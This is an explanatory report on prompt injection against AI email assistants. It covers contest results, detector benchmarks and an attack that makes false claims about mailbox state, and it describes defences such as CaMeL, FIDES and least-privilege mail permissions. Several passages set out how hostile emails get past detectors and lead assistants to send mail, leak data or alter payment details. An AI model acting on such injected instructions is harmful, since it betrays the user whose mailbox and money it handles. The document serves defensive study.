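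The contest attracted 839 participants, who made 461,640 submissions containing 208,095 distinct prompts. The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and used two models, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o-mini to prioritise some instructions over others, and attacks on it succeeded less often. The table's second column shows how the defences performed against teams attacking GPT-4o-mini at the hardest level, and the third gives an average over all four levels. The organisers reran the detectors on attacks that had triggered the send tool and on 1,000 real office emails from Enron.

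| Defence | Teams that beat it | Average tries before first success | Attacks caught in the rerun | False alarms on Enron mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% | 89 | 60.4–67.8% | 0% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | not given | does not detect | does not detect |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 | 76.1–94.9% | 4.0–5.7% |
| LLM judge | 31.8% | 506 | 99.4% | 5.0% |
| Combined defences | 16.6% | not given | 99.8% | 10.0% |

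The last two columns come from separate runs, so a detector may not achieve both figures at one setting. The third column shows averages, and results varied enormously between teams. Even so, the order is fairly consistent, with the judge the hardest single defence to beat and the text classifier the easiest.

Every defence in the table failed against some teams in the first phase. In the second, during March and April 2025, no team beat GPT-4o-mini with all the defences running together, the best result for any defence in the contest. By then the organisers had updated the classifier and TaskTracker, rewritten the judge's prompt, and added delimiters and a blocklist of earlier attacks and their paraphrases. They acknowledge they can't tell which change made the difference. The second phase was also shorter, with about a quarter as many submissions.

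A low attack success rate can mean that the model is failing to process its input, rather than that the defence works. With long inputs, almost no attack on Phi-3 succeeded when spotlighting was on. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that the small model couldn't cope with the formatting, in which case it would have handled legitimate mail badly too. The GPT-4o-mini result is more informative because that model remained useful.

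Fewer than 1% of first-phase submissions succeeded from start to finish, partly because evading a detector tends to weaken an attack. About 19% of the submissions that a detector caught made the assistant call the send tool, compared with 4% of those that got through. Wording forceful enough to control the model is easier to recognise, and softening it to pass as business mail often makes the attack fail.

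The number of emails in the input also mattered. GPT-4o-mini resisted attacks best when there were only two emails, with the attack in the second, and attacks succeeded more often when there were ten. Abdelnabi and colleagues think this may point to a limit of instruction-ranking training. This result is also a reason to let retrieval add only a few messages to each task.

Participants in the contest received feedback on every attempt, an advantage that a stranger writing to the clerk would not normally have. But attacks were also easier to detect in the contest, because the simulated user never asked the assistant to send anything, so every outgoing message was wrong by definition. The clerk's assistant exists to answer suppliers, so a judge examining the supplier's email would have to distinguish a proper request for a reply from an improper one.

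### Newer models on the same attacks

After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the attacks on models that participants could not target during it. The attacks triggered an unauthorised tool call in 58% of cases on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini, 32% on Meta SecAlign and 22.8% on GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. The researchers put the emails in the tool-result slot for both GPT-5 models so that instruction ranking could take effect.

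In earlier tests, Meta SecAlign had scored below 5%, and GPT-5 had scored at most 0.2% in tests of agents. Those tests mostly used a small number of fixed attack templates, but people competing for a prize would not limit themselves to templates. A buyer can therefore infer little from low scores on such tests about how a model will handle attacks that people write specifically to defeat it.

The researchers then had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on the techniques that had worked. These succeeded 18% of the time against GPT-5.4 mini and 2% of the time against GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 did far worse in the study by Wu and colleagues described below, where the attacks were written specifically for email agents, so the 2% figure doesn't show that training had nearly solved the problem for that model.

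### Do detectors keep working when the attacks change?

The contest data has since become standard for training and testing detectors. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, used it to build a detector that estimates whether an attack will get past the defences, trigger a tool call, and give that call the recipient and content the attacker wants. Their framework combines these estimates with fixed rules and a check for conflicts between the user's request and the email's instructions.

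They first trained and tested simple text models on a random split of data from both phases of the contest. They then trained on the first phase and tested on the second, which is closer to real use, where a detector faces attacks written after its training. The F1 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. For predicting whether an email would trigger a tool call, F1 dropped from 0.527 on the random split to 0.077 on the second phase. For predicting whether an attack would succeed completely, it dropped from 0.167 to zero.

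Hashmi and colleagues found that predictions stayed much more accurate once the assistant had issued a tool call. In the second phase, F1 for predicting whether the call had the attacker's intended recipient was still 0.939. This score is less impressive than it looks, because about 84% of calls in the first phase had that recipient, so a detector that always answered "yes" would have scored about 0.91 there. On a measure that such guessing can't inflate, the result was only 0.625, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

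Their work on false alarms is more encouraging. A detector trained on two collections of attacks wrongly flagged 65.2% of harmless texts that contained suspicious-looking words such as "ignore". Adding such texts to the training data cut the rate to 0.6%, with only a small loss in detection on one of the attack collections. However, the added texts and the test texts came from the same set of 339, so the detector may have partly learned that set's style. Across five benchmarks at a strict setting, the full framework averaged an F1 of 0.406, against 0.216 for the best of five existing detectors. This is a clear improvement, but still far too low for a detector to be the only safeguard.

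Other detectors have reportedly scored much higher on the contest data. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy of 90.8% to 95.6%, with false alarms on 1.7% to 5.5% of clean messages. The method measures how much a message differs in meaning from a clean version of itself. A supplier's email arrives without a clean version, so the scores don't show how well the method would work in a mailbox.

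*CourtGuard* (2025) reports results for three models used directly as detectors, which illustrate the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. The model that did best on the contest data classified 95.68% of it correctly, but only 58.48% of the harmless texts with suspicious words. The model that did best on those harmless texts classified 99.09% of them correctly, but only 17.42% of the contest data.

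A buyer comparing detectors by their published scores could easily pick a bad one. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen detectors on three benchmarks, with each detector set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless inputs. One benchmark, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and code with instructions inserted. The other two, AgentDojo and τ-bench, supply the records and confirmations that an AI agent receives from its tools.

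| Detector | Attacks caught on BIPIA | On AgentDojo | On τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |

PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which probably explains much of its lead on that benchmark. Horizon-Labs was trained on inputs like those an agent handles, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and any of the three benchmarks. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs that resemble its training data in form, and that training on the same attack wording in another form helps little.

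False alarms varied just as widely. At its normal setting, PIGuard would have stopped 59.8% of the AgentDojo tasks that contained no attack, while Horizon-Labs would have stopped none. PIGuard even flagged, with complete confidence, a harmless notice that a password had been updated. The detectors' false-alarm behaviour was fairly consistent between the two agent benchmarks, unlike their detection, so a company can learn something useful by running a detector on its own assistant's ordinary traffic. Liu's attacks were all fixed in advance, and detection rates would be lower against attackers who adapted to the detector.

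### False claims about the mailbox

The email-specific attack by Wu and colleagues used false claims about the mailbox's technical state to make harmful actions look like mailbox maintenance. Instruction ranking is poorly suited to stopping this attack because the email doesn't openly conflict with the user's request.

The controlled test used assistants built on four frameworks (LangChain, LlamaIndex, Griptape and aiwaves-cn/agents) and six models. The researchers tested each combination with five emails for each of their four categories of harm, for a total of 480 trials. The attacks succeeded in 73.54% of trials overall. The success rate was lowest against Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 57.5%, and highest against DeepSeek-V3.2, at 85%. Against GPT-5.2 it was 72.5%.

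The attack's success depended mostly on the false claim. When the researchers removed it and kept the rest of the email, the average success rate dropped to 23.13%. The strongest general-purpose attack they tried for comparison, which used a search to refine its wording in advance, succeeded 33.13% of the time. The four popular spam and phishing classifiers they tested each flagged only 6 to 11 of the 120 attack emails.

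The researchers tested 63 working email applications using their own mailboxes and invented private data. They ran each application on Gmail with all six models, and ran the compatible ones on up to ten email services with GPT-5.2. The attack eventually extracted private mail in all 870 combinations. Of the 63 applications, 57 acted without asking the user to confirm. The applications came from GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers publish code and models, so the result may not apply to the assistants that Google and Microsoft build into their mail products.

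### Which defences reduced the damage

Wu and colleagues repeated the 480 controlled trials with each of several defences in place.

| Defence | What it does | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 73.54% |
| Four generic prompt defences | Warn the model, repeat the user's request, or mark the email | 71.25–72.92% |
| Email-specific warning | Tells the model not to act on unverified claims about the mailbox | 60.63% |
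| Two generic detectors | Check whether the email contains prompt injection | 70.21–71.04% |
| Email-specific detector | Adds a warning to mail that makes such claims | 69.58% |
| Task-alignment checking (AlignmentCheck) | Blocks actions that seem to depart from the user's goal | 37.50% |
| Tool-permission policy (Progent) | Blocks tool calls outside the user's task | 26.67% |
| Mailbox-state check (EmailStateGuard) | Checks the claim with the mail server, then checks the action | 0% |

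The generic prompt defences and detectors made almost no difference. A warning written with this attack in mind did somewhat better, but more than half the attacks still succeeded. The large reductions in successful attacks came from software that checked the assistant's actions before it took them.

Some of the weak results need qualifying. The email-specific detector only put a warning in front of the message, without blocking it, so its 69.58% measures the warning's effect on the models. A product that quarantined flagged mail might have done better. The contest's version of spotlighting replaced every space, while the researchers' version labelled the email's origin, so its failure is weak evidence against the contest's version. The researchers also left out models trained specifically against prompt injection, such as SecAlign, because they couldn't apply that training to commercial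 models.

The contest's LLM judge caught 99.4% of first-phase attacks, but when Wu and colleagues asked a language model to look for prompt injection, 71.04% of their attacks still succeeded. The studies used different prompts and models, so the results aren't directly comparable. A plausible reason for much of the gap is that technical notices are a normal part of email, and a detector can't tell from the wording whether a notice is true.

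EmailStateGuard uses the assistant's own authenticated connection to the mail server to check whether the mailbox is in the state described in the email, and blocks the related action if it isn't. Even when the description is accurate, the guard checks that the tool, recipient and scope of the action fit the user's task.

The prototype guard stopped all 480 attacks, but Wu and colleagues tested it against the same attack they had studied before designing it. The result shows that the guard fixes the flaw they had identified, but not how it would do against an attacker who knew about it and used a different false claim. They also don't report how often it blocks legitimate actions, which a company would need to know before installing it.

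The first check is narrow, as the clerk's case shows. A mail server can confirm that a mailbox is full, but it has no record of whether a supplier has changed banks. The guard's second check, on whether the action fits the user's task, is more general, and other developers should probably copy it first.

Wu and colleagues reported their findings to 67 vendors, the makers of the four frameworks and the 63 applications. Twenty-two acknowledged the risk, including all four framework makers. The reports led to 16 CVE identifiers, the reference numbers given to publicly catalogued security flaws. The flaws had not been fixed when the paper was published. The researchers withheld the identifiers to protect users, so a company can't use them to check whether its own assistant is affected.

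### Why a detector cannot authorise a reply

These measures are worth having. Cleaning removes hidden instructions before the model can process them, and a detector with few false alarms can block crude attacks with little disruption. In the contest, teams that beat the LLM judge needed almost six times as many tries as those that beat the text classifier. That extra work may be enough to make an attack unprofitable for a criminal sending the same email to thousands of companies.

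A detector is less of an obstacle to an attacker who wants one large payment from one company and can practise on his own copy of the assistant. Detectors in commercial products have already failed. Microsoft's, for example, did not stop EchoLeak.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that better separation of instructions from data won't eliminate prompt injection. Whether information should be shared depends on who is asking, who will receive it, and what the people involved expect. An attacker can always invent a context in which a forbidden transfer looks legitimate, and tightening the rules to block it will also block legitimate transfers. The argument is about what is possible in principle and gives no failure rate, so a better detector could still be useful. It fits the trials by Wu and colleagues, in which the models accepted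 a false context and acted sensibly within it.

The supplier's email poses the same difficulty without any technical trick. Honest suppliers also ask customers to confirm amounts and record new account numbers, so an assistant that ignored every request in incoming mail would be useless to the clerk. An assistant that acts on requests must verify that the sender is entitled to request the action, and even a careful reading of the email can't establish that. A detector's score is a reasonable basis for quarantining the message, but not for changing the account number.

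## How can software keep incoming mail from choosing the assistant's actions?

A detector has to judge whether the supplier's email is honest. Other designs avoid that judgement by limiting what the model can do once an email has fooled it, which their developers assume will happen sooner or later. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state the principle in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*: once an assistant has taken in untrusted content, that content must have no way to trigger a harmful action. The drawback is that such an assistant can do only the kinds of task its developers allowed for.

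"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" describes six design patterns and applies three of them to an email and calendar assistant. In one, the assistant fixes its plan before it reads any mail. In another, it has a model without tools read the mail. In the third, it writes its plan as a program.

### Fixing the plan before reading

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model lists the tool calls needed for the user's request before it reads any mail. The surrounding software then makes those calls and refuses any others. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. The plan has two steps, reading the calendar and sending an email to the boss's address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a third step or redirect the email, because the steps and the recipient were fixed before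 the model read the entry.

The hidden instruction can still rewrite the body of the email. This weakness matters more when the assistant replies to a stranger. If the clerk asks for a reply to the supplier based on recent mail, the plan must include a search and a reply. Hidden text could then make the assistant search for something confidential and encode it in the reply with invisible characters, while still following the plan.

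The plan also has to be flexible. If a user asks the assistant to tell their regular collaborators about a holiday, the assistant must first find out who they are, so the plan needs a step such as "send one message to each person found".

### One model reads, another acts

The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it is never given untrusted content. A quarantined model processes the untrusted content and has no tools.

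The quarantined model's summary could contain an injected instruction, so ordinary code stores the summary under a name such as `$VAR` instead of passing it to the privileged model. The privileged model can instruct the code to send `$VAR` to a particular address without seeing its content, and the code inserts the text when it sends the message.

A simpler version works when a yes or no answer is enough. Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. At worst, a malicious file is included in the email, but its sender could already get a file included by sending a real invoice.

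Beurer-Kellner and colleagues stress that an email can still fool the quarantined model. If that model drafts a reply, the attacker may control the wording, and the draft may leak any private data the model received. The company can reduce the risk of a leak by giving the model that reads the supplier's email only that email.

### CaMeL: a program with rules attached to its data

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, turns the plan into a short program. The privileged model writes the program from the user's request alone, and ordinary software called an interpreter runs it. When the program needs a fact from an email, the interpreter sends the email to a quarantined model and stores the answer.

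CaMeL also deals with a problem that the dual LLM pattern leaves open. Suppose the program uses the quarantined model to find a supplier's address in an email, and hidden text makes it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model never sees the address, so it can't detect the switch. CaMeL tags every value with its source and who may read it, and the interpreter runs a rule that checks these tags before each tool call. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a study that builds on CaMeL, describes each rule as a Python function that inspects the call and its arguments, then allows or denies it and gives a reason. A rule for sending mail could refuse any address that came from the body of an email.

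CaMeL can still leak private data. Its developers demonstrated two such leaks against their own system, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026). One used errors that an attacker can trigger. If a program stops only when a private value meets some condition, an outsider who sees that the next step never happened learns something about the value. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the problem to Python, in which an error can change what a program does next, which makes its data flows hard to check in advance.

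### FIDES: labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which keeps the usual cycle of the model choosing one tool call at a time. FIDES adds information-flow control, in which ordinary code uses labels on data to enforce where the data may go. Each piece of data has an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted based on its origin, and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read it.

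Labels combine cautiously. Anything derived from an untrusted item is untrusted. If a text draws on one item with permitted readers R₁ and another with permitted readers R₂, only people on both lists may read the result:

R = R₁ ∩ R₂

The assistant may send the text only if every recipient is a permitted reader.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* illustrates this with a user called Alex, who asks an assistant to deal with his unanswered mail. Priya has sent him a preview of the sales figures, and Marco, who isn't entitled to see them, has asked about sales. Once the assistant has read both emails, only Alex may read its draft ({Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}), so it can't answer Marco without approval. No one is attacking the assistant in this example, so the check also catches an ordinary mistake by the model, which a prompt injection detector would not.

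Costa and colleagues combine the reader check with an integrity rule that allows an action with consequences only if trusted data led to it. With the reader check alone, a hostile email could still determine which action the assistant takes, though the check would limit who could receive the data.

If the integrity rule were applied naively, reading one email would make the model's whole conversation untrusted, and the software would then refuse to send anything. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name, much as in the dual LLM pattern. The planning model can ask a quarantined model about the contents and specify the form of the answer. The rules can let an untrusted yes-or-no answer influence an action but not untrusted free text, because a yes or no gives an attacker only one bit of influence, while free text can contain a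 whole new instruction.

### The supplier's invoice, step by step

Suppose the clerk's company builds its assistant with labels of this kind. The clerk types, "Check this supplier's new invoice against our order and reply to them." The planning model sees only that request and proposes these steps:

```
message = newest_message(from = supplier.address_on_file)
invoice = reader_model(message, form = invoice_fields)
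order   = open_order(supplier, invoice.order_number)
agrees  = (invoice.amount == order.amount)

send(to = supplier.address_on_file, text = amount_reply(agrees))

if invoice.account != supplier.account_on_file:
    ask_clerk_to_phone(supplier)
```

The reader model, which has no tools, fills in the form described earlier for attached images, with an added field for the order number. Ordinary code makes both comparisons, so the planning model never needs to see what the supplier wrote. The order number comes from the invoice, so the sender can influence which order the code looks up, but the code searches only open orders with this supplier.

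The data then has these labels:

| Data | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk's request | Trusted | Accounts department |
| Supplier's address on file | Trusted | Accounts department, supplier |
| Amount and account number on the invoice | Untrusted | Accounts department, supplier |
| Amount on the order | Trusted | Accounts department, supplier |
| Account number on file | Trusted | Accounts department |
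| Whether the amounts agree | Untrusted | Accounts department, supplier |
| Whether the account numbers agree | Untrusted | Accounts department |

The rule for sending mail requires that both the recipient and the decision to send be trusted. The text may depend on untrusted data if every recipient is allowed to read that data. The reply meets these conditions because its address comes from the company's records and the supplier is allowed to know whether the amounts agree.

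The rule for changing a payment record is stricter, because the new account number must also be trusted. The number on the invoice is untrusted, as is anything the software derives from it, so the software blocks the change no matter how persuasive the email is. The clerk has to phone the supplier to check and then enter the account number the supplier gives, which the software labels as the clerk's input.

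The supplier receives this reply:

> Thank you for your invoice. The amount agrees with our order. This message does not confirm any change of bank details, which we check by telephone.

The last sentence appears in every reply, whatever the account comparison showed. If the assistant included it only when the numbers differed, a fraudster could tell from the wording whether he had guessed the account on file. FIDES would not catch that leak, because it tracks data that the assistant copies into a message but not what an outsider can infer from the assistant's choice of steps. The company has to prevent the leak when it writes the templates.

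If the code and labels are correct, a hidden instruction in this email cannot make the assistant forward the clerk's mail, add a recipient to the reply, search for a competitor's prices or alter the payment record.

The instruction can still make the reader model enter a false amount. Comparing the amount with the order exposes this when the order states a fixed price. A bill for electricity or hours worked has no fixed price to compare with, so the software can accept a false amount that has the correct data type.

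A false summary also remains possible. Costa and colleagues describe an email that tells the quarantined model to return an empty summary, and Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers explicitly excluded attacks that affect only text from its scope. The invoice email that Barracuda described is one of these attacks, and labels on the assistant's tool calls don't prevent an employee from changing the account number in the payment system by hand.

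The clerk can also accidentally bypass the labels. These systems normally treat whatever the user types as trusted. If the clerk copies the new account number from the email into a request to the assistant, the number loses its untrusted label. A payment tool should therefore require a record of the telephone check even when the number appears to come from the clerk.

### What the benchmark figures show

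Most published figures come from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings. The "workspace" setting, which covers email and calendars, is the closest to an email assistant's work. Costa and colleagues ran an ordinary agent and FIDES on it using GPT-4o, with and without the label checks. The percentages show how many tasks were completed when there was no attack.

| Design | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
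|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The label checks stopped every attack, and hiding untrusted text in variables recovered some of the usefulness lost to the checks. The paper's headline result is that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than an ordinary agent running the same checks. But average completion across the four settings fell from about 84% with an unprotected agent to 50% with FIDES. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew to 16%, and FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

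AgentDojo's own scorer counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks, where the table shows zero. The researchers inspected such cases by hand and excluded attacks that the software had blocked, messages that the rules allowed, and attacks that changed only text. They also labelled as untrusted exactly the data fields that the benchmark's attacks used. A company can't know in advance where attacks will appear, though for email it can mark every incoming message as untrusted. The tested version did not include the typed answers described above, so the figures don't measure how well those work.

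Narisetty and colleagues cite results in which CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and blocked all attacks of the kinds it is designed to stop. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens. These results can't be compared directly with those for FIDES because the models and rules were different.

AgentDojo's attacks are older than these defences, and Narisetty and colleagues' main criticism of the whole field is that it tests defences against older attacks. Twelve defences that relied on the model or on detectors also did well against fixed attacks, but when researchers wrote attacks aimed at each one, the attacks succeeded against most of them more than 90% of the time. Nobody has tested systems that check actions as thoroughly.

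Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe ran a small test of Progent, the tool-permission system that Wu and colleagues also included in their trials. On a small open model, Progent cut average attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written to get around it succeeded 2.6% of the time, but Narisetty and colleagues warn that this attack may have been weak. Progent also reduced task completion under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the defended agent made about 15 times as many model calls.

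Progent's results suggest how much the choice of attack matters. Its developers reported 1.0% attack success on AgentDojo, but the email-specific attack by Wu and colleagues got past it in more than a quarter of trials. Progent checks the name and arguments of each tool call without tracking where the data came from, so CaMeL and FIDES might well do better against that attack. Until someone tests them on it, their 0% attack success rates on AgentDojo are weak evidence of how they would handle attacks written specifically for email agents.

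### Successors and early deployments

*CaMeLoT* extends CaMeL to handle requirements about the order of events, such as "confirm new bank details only after a telephone check". It argues that these are awkward to express in CaMeL because each rule covers a single moment in a task. It proposes writing rules in temporal logic, a formal language for such requirements, and checking the program against them before it runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) adapts CaMeL to groups of cooperating agents.

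*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where planning everything in advance is much harder. The programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 213 lines of code, compared with about 5 calls and 52 lines for CaMeL on AgentDojo. An assistant that uses a mail service's own search and send functions avoids most of that complexity, which is a good reason to prefer it to one that clicks through the mail program's screens.

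FIDES has moved furthest towards ordinary use. On 20 May 2026 Microsoft released it as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building AI agents, with a sample email program. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes two gaps. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the software treats that tool's output as trusted and public, which is the wrong default for anything that fetches mail. If the main model reads an untrusted message directly, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer removes that message. Microsoft has also added experimental label checks to GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line assistant for programmers.

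SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* reported that no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL or the dual LLM pattern. That claim is slightly too strong, because Microsoft's toolkit now offers the dual LLM pattern as an experimental option that developers can turn on. It still seems broadly right, since the option protects no one until developers build it into an assistant.

### "Please send the report to Anna"

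All these designs face the same objection, which is that legitimate mail also contains requests. A colleague who writes "please send the report to Anna" expects the assistant to send it, but the assistant can't if mail can never determine its actions.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think the conflict is rare, because an email assistant's choice and sequence of actions should hardly ever depend on untrusted data. AgentDojo's workspace tasks seem to support this, since Costa and colleagues found that only 5% of them require the assistant to read something before it can decide what to do next. For AgentDojo's banking tasks, the share is 43.8%. Many of those ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks them by design. An accounts clerk's mail probably resembles the banking tasks more than a request to summarise the day's meetings.

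In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to test this weakness. Its 60 tasks include helpful instructions from third parties, which the agent has to follow to finish the job. *AutoDojo* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, reports that they found CaMeL suffered no successful attacks but also completed no tasks, with every model they tried. *AutoDojo* adds that CaMeL needs extensive rules written for each setting, so the result may reflect missing rules more than the design itself.

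*AutoDojo* also sorts the 60 tasks by how much the user's request leaves open. Eighteen are fully specified, 30 leave open a detail such as a recipient or an amount, and 12 leave open the action itself. The tasks concern shopping, software projects and daily life, so the proportions don't apply to a mailbox, but the distinction does. If the clerk asks the assistant to answer the supplier, the clerk has specified the action and the email only supplies details, whereas a request to "deal with whatever the supplier wants" lets the email determine the action.

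Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote pairs of nearly identical messages about a workshop, for a user who had asked the assistant to handle scheduling mail and send confirmations. In the harmless version, the sender invites the assistant to send a confirmation, and it should do so because the user's instruction covers it. In the hostile version, the sender claims that somebody has already authorised the assistant to act, but this claim does not expand what the user has allowed.

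Users can authorize actions through **rules written in advance**. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) lists some systems in which people write detailed permissions for an agent and others in which a model generates them from the user's request. For the report, a rule might say that when a member of the project team asks for it, the assistant may send the current version to anyone else on the team. The email can trigger the rule, but the user has already chosen the file and the possible recipients. The software also has to verify the sender, because a message forged to look like it came from a team member would otherwise trigger the rule.

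A very strict rule is to block any message or change whose target doesn't appear in the user's own request. In *CapLite*, Alfred and Bob (2026) tested a gate that enforces this rule. It stopped all 30 attacks in their small set and blocked 1 of 30 legitimate tasks. It also blocked all five tasks in a separate set where the user named a person instead of typing an address. A request like "Send it to Anna" would be blocked for the same reason. The obvious fix is to look Anna up in the company's directory. Using the user's automatically saved contacts would be less safe, because a stranger could get into them by writing under the name Anna.

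Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes a related rule in a small mail connector. The connector refuses some recipients depending on where the assistant read their address.

**Narrow task types** remove the need to write a rule for every situation. Costa and colleagues suggest having a quarantined model choose from a short list, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding an email, and showing the planning model only that choice. The clerk's company might use "confirm an amount", "give a delivery date", "send a copy of an order" and "other". Each type except "other" has its own fixed steps, recipients and permitted data. A hostile email can still make the quarantined model choose the wrong type, so the company should include only actions it would be willing to take at any supplier's request. It should leave out changes to bank details, even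 if honest suppliers often ask for them.

For anything in "other", the assistant can prepare a draft and let the clerk decide what to do. Agent Framework can turn a blocked tool call into a request for approval. Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and changes to vendor details, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*.

Narisetty and colleagues regard tasks that must act on untrusted content as the deepest open problem for these designs. They note that asking the user brings back a human judgement that an attacker can target, and that people who see too many requests stop reading them. The severity of this problem depends on how much mail ends up in "other", which a company can estimate before buying by sorting a month of its past mail into the proposed types. If most messages fit, the assistant can handle them with few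 interruptions, but if half land in "other", the clerk will be approving replies all day, and a draft-only assistant would do the same work with less risk.

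## How much access does the assistant need?

A draft-only assistant is safer if its permissions actually prevent it from sending email. Least privilege means giving the assistant only the data and actions its current task needs. Even if a malicious email from a supplier takes complete control of the model, the attacker gains only the data and actions already available to the assistant.

### How an assistant gets into a mailbox

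The clerk connects an assistant to a mailbox through a procedure called OAuth. The mail provider lists the permission scopes the assistant is requesting, which are named rights such as reading or sending mail. If the clerk agrees, the provider issues a token, a string of characters that the assistant's software sends with every request. The software never receives the clerk's password.

The provider checks whether the token covers each request, but not why the software made it. A request to send mail looks the same whether the clerk asked for it or a hidden instruction in an invoice caused it.

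Microsoft Graph, the interface through which other software reaches Microsoft 365, offers two types of access. With delegated access, the software acts for a signed-in user, and Microsoft describes the `Mail.Read` permission as covering that user's mailbox. With application access, the software works without a signed-in user. `Mail.Read` can then cover every mailbox in the organisation, and `Mail.Send` lets the software send mail as any user. An assistant that answers one clerk's mail needs only delegated access.

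Application access always requires an administrator's consent, but according to the same reference, delegated permission to read, change, delete and send mail does not. Unless the company has tightened its consent settings, the clerk may be able to connect an assistant with that access without anyone in IT knowing.

### Drafting without sending

The two providers divide up the mailbox differently.

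| Right | Gmail scope | Graph permission |
|---|---|---|
| See headers but not message text | `gmail.metadata` | `Mail.ReadBasic` |
| Read all mail | `gmail.readonly` | `Mail.Read` |
| Write drafts | `gmail.compose`, which also allows sending | `Mail.ReadWrite`, which also allows changing and deleting mail |
| Send mail | `gmail.send` | `Mail.Send` |
| Change mailbox settings | `gmail.settings.basic` | `MailboxSettings.ReadWrite` |

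Gmail has no scope for drafts alone, so an application that can save a reply to the supplier in the drafts folder can also send it. Google describes the `gmail.compose` scope as "Manage drafts and send emails". According to *Method*, Google's reference page for the command that sends an existing draft, this scope is sufficient.

Microsoft Graph does separate drafting from sending. `Mail.ReadWrite` excludes sending, so Microsoft's servers will reject any attempt to send a message by an assistant that lacks `Mail.Send`, even if the assistant's software is faulty. But `Mail.ReadWrite` covers much more than drafts. An assistant with this permission could delete the real supplier's last email, which contains the old account number.

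From 31 December 2026, `Mail.ReadWrite` will no longer be enough for software to change the subject, body or recipients of a message that is not a draft. Those changes will require a new permission and an administrator's consent, according to Microsoft's *Upcoming Breaking Changes to Modifying Sensitive Email Properties via Graph API* (2026). The announcement does not mention deleting messages, so buyers should assume that `Mail.ReadWrite` will still allow it.

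### What a draft-only product must enforce itself

Microsoft can enforce the difference between an assistant that only drafts replies and one that sends them on approval through Graph's permissions, but on Gmail only the assistant's own software enforces it.

On 1 May 2026, Google opened a public preview of a server that connects AI agents to Workspace, its office suite, according to Google's *New* (2026). The server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Google tells developers setting it up for Gmail to request the `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.compose` scopes. Drag's *Gmail MCP Server*, a software company's guide, counted ten tools in July 2026, including one for creating drafts but none for sending or deleting mail. The model therefore cannot send mail through this server, although its access token would allow it. Google's *MCP Tools Reference*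 lists three scopes that the draft-creating tool accepts, and all three allow sending.

The first step is to leave out the send tool. Nylas, a company that sells email connections to developers, recommends this for any assistant that only labels and drafts emails. Leaving it out isn't enough if the model can still reach the email account's access token. For example, an assistant that can run code could call Gmail directly if the token were stored where that code could read it.

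It is safer to keep the token in a small separate program that accepts a few fixed requests, such as "read this thread" and "save this draft", and rejects all others. The model and any code it writes can communicate only with that program. A company buying a draft-only assistant for Gmail should ask the vendor which component holds the token and what, besides an instruction to the model, stops that component from sending email.

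### Five limits on access

The company can limit the assistant's access by mailbox, message, action, recipient and time. Providers enforce some of these limits, and the assistant's software has to enforce the rest.

The clerk's assistant needs access to one mailbox. Graph has separate permissions, ending in `.Shared`, for mailboxes that others have shared with the user. The assistant shouldn't request them unless the clerk answers mail from a shared mailbox.

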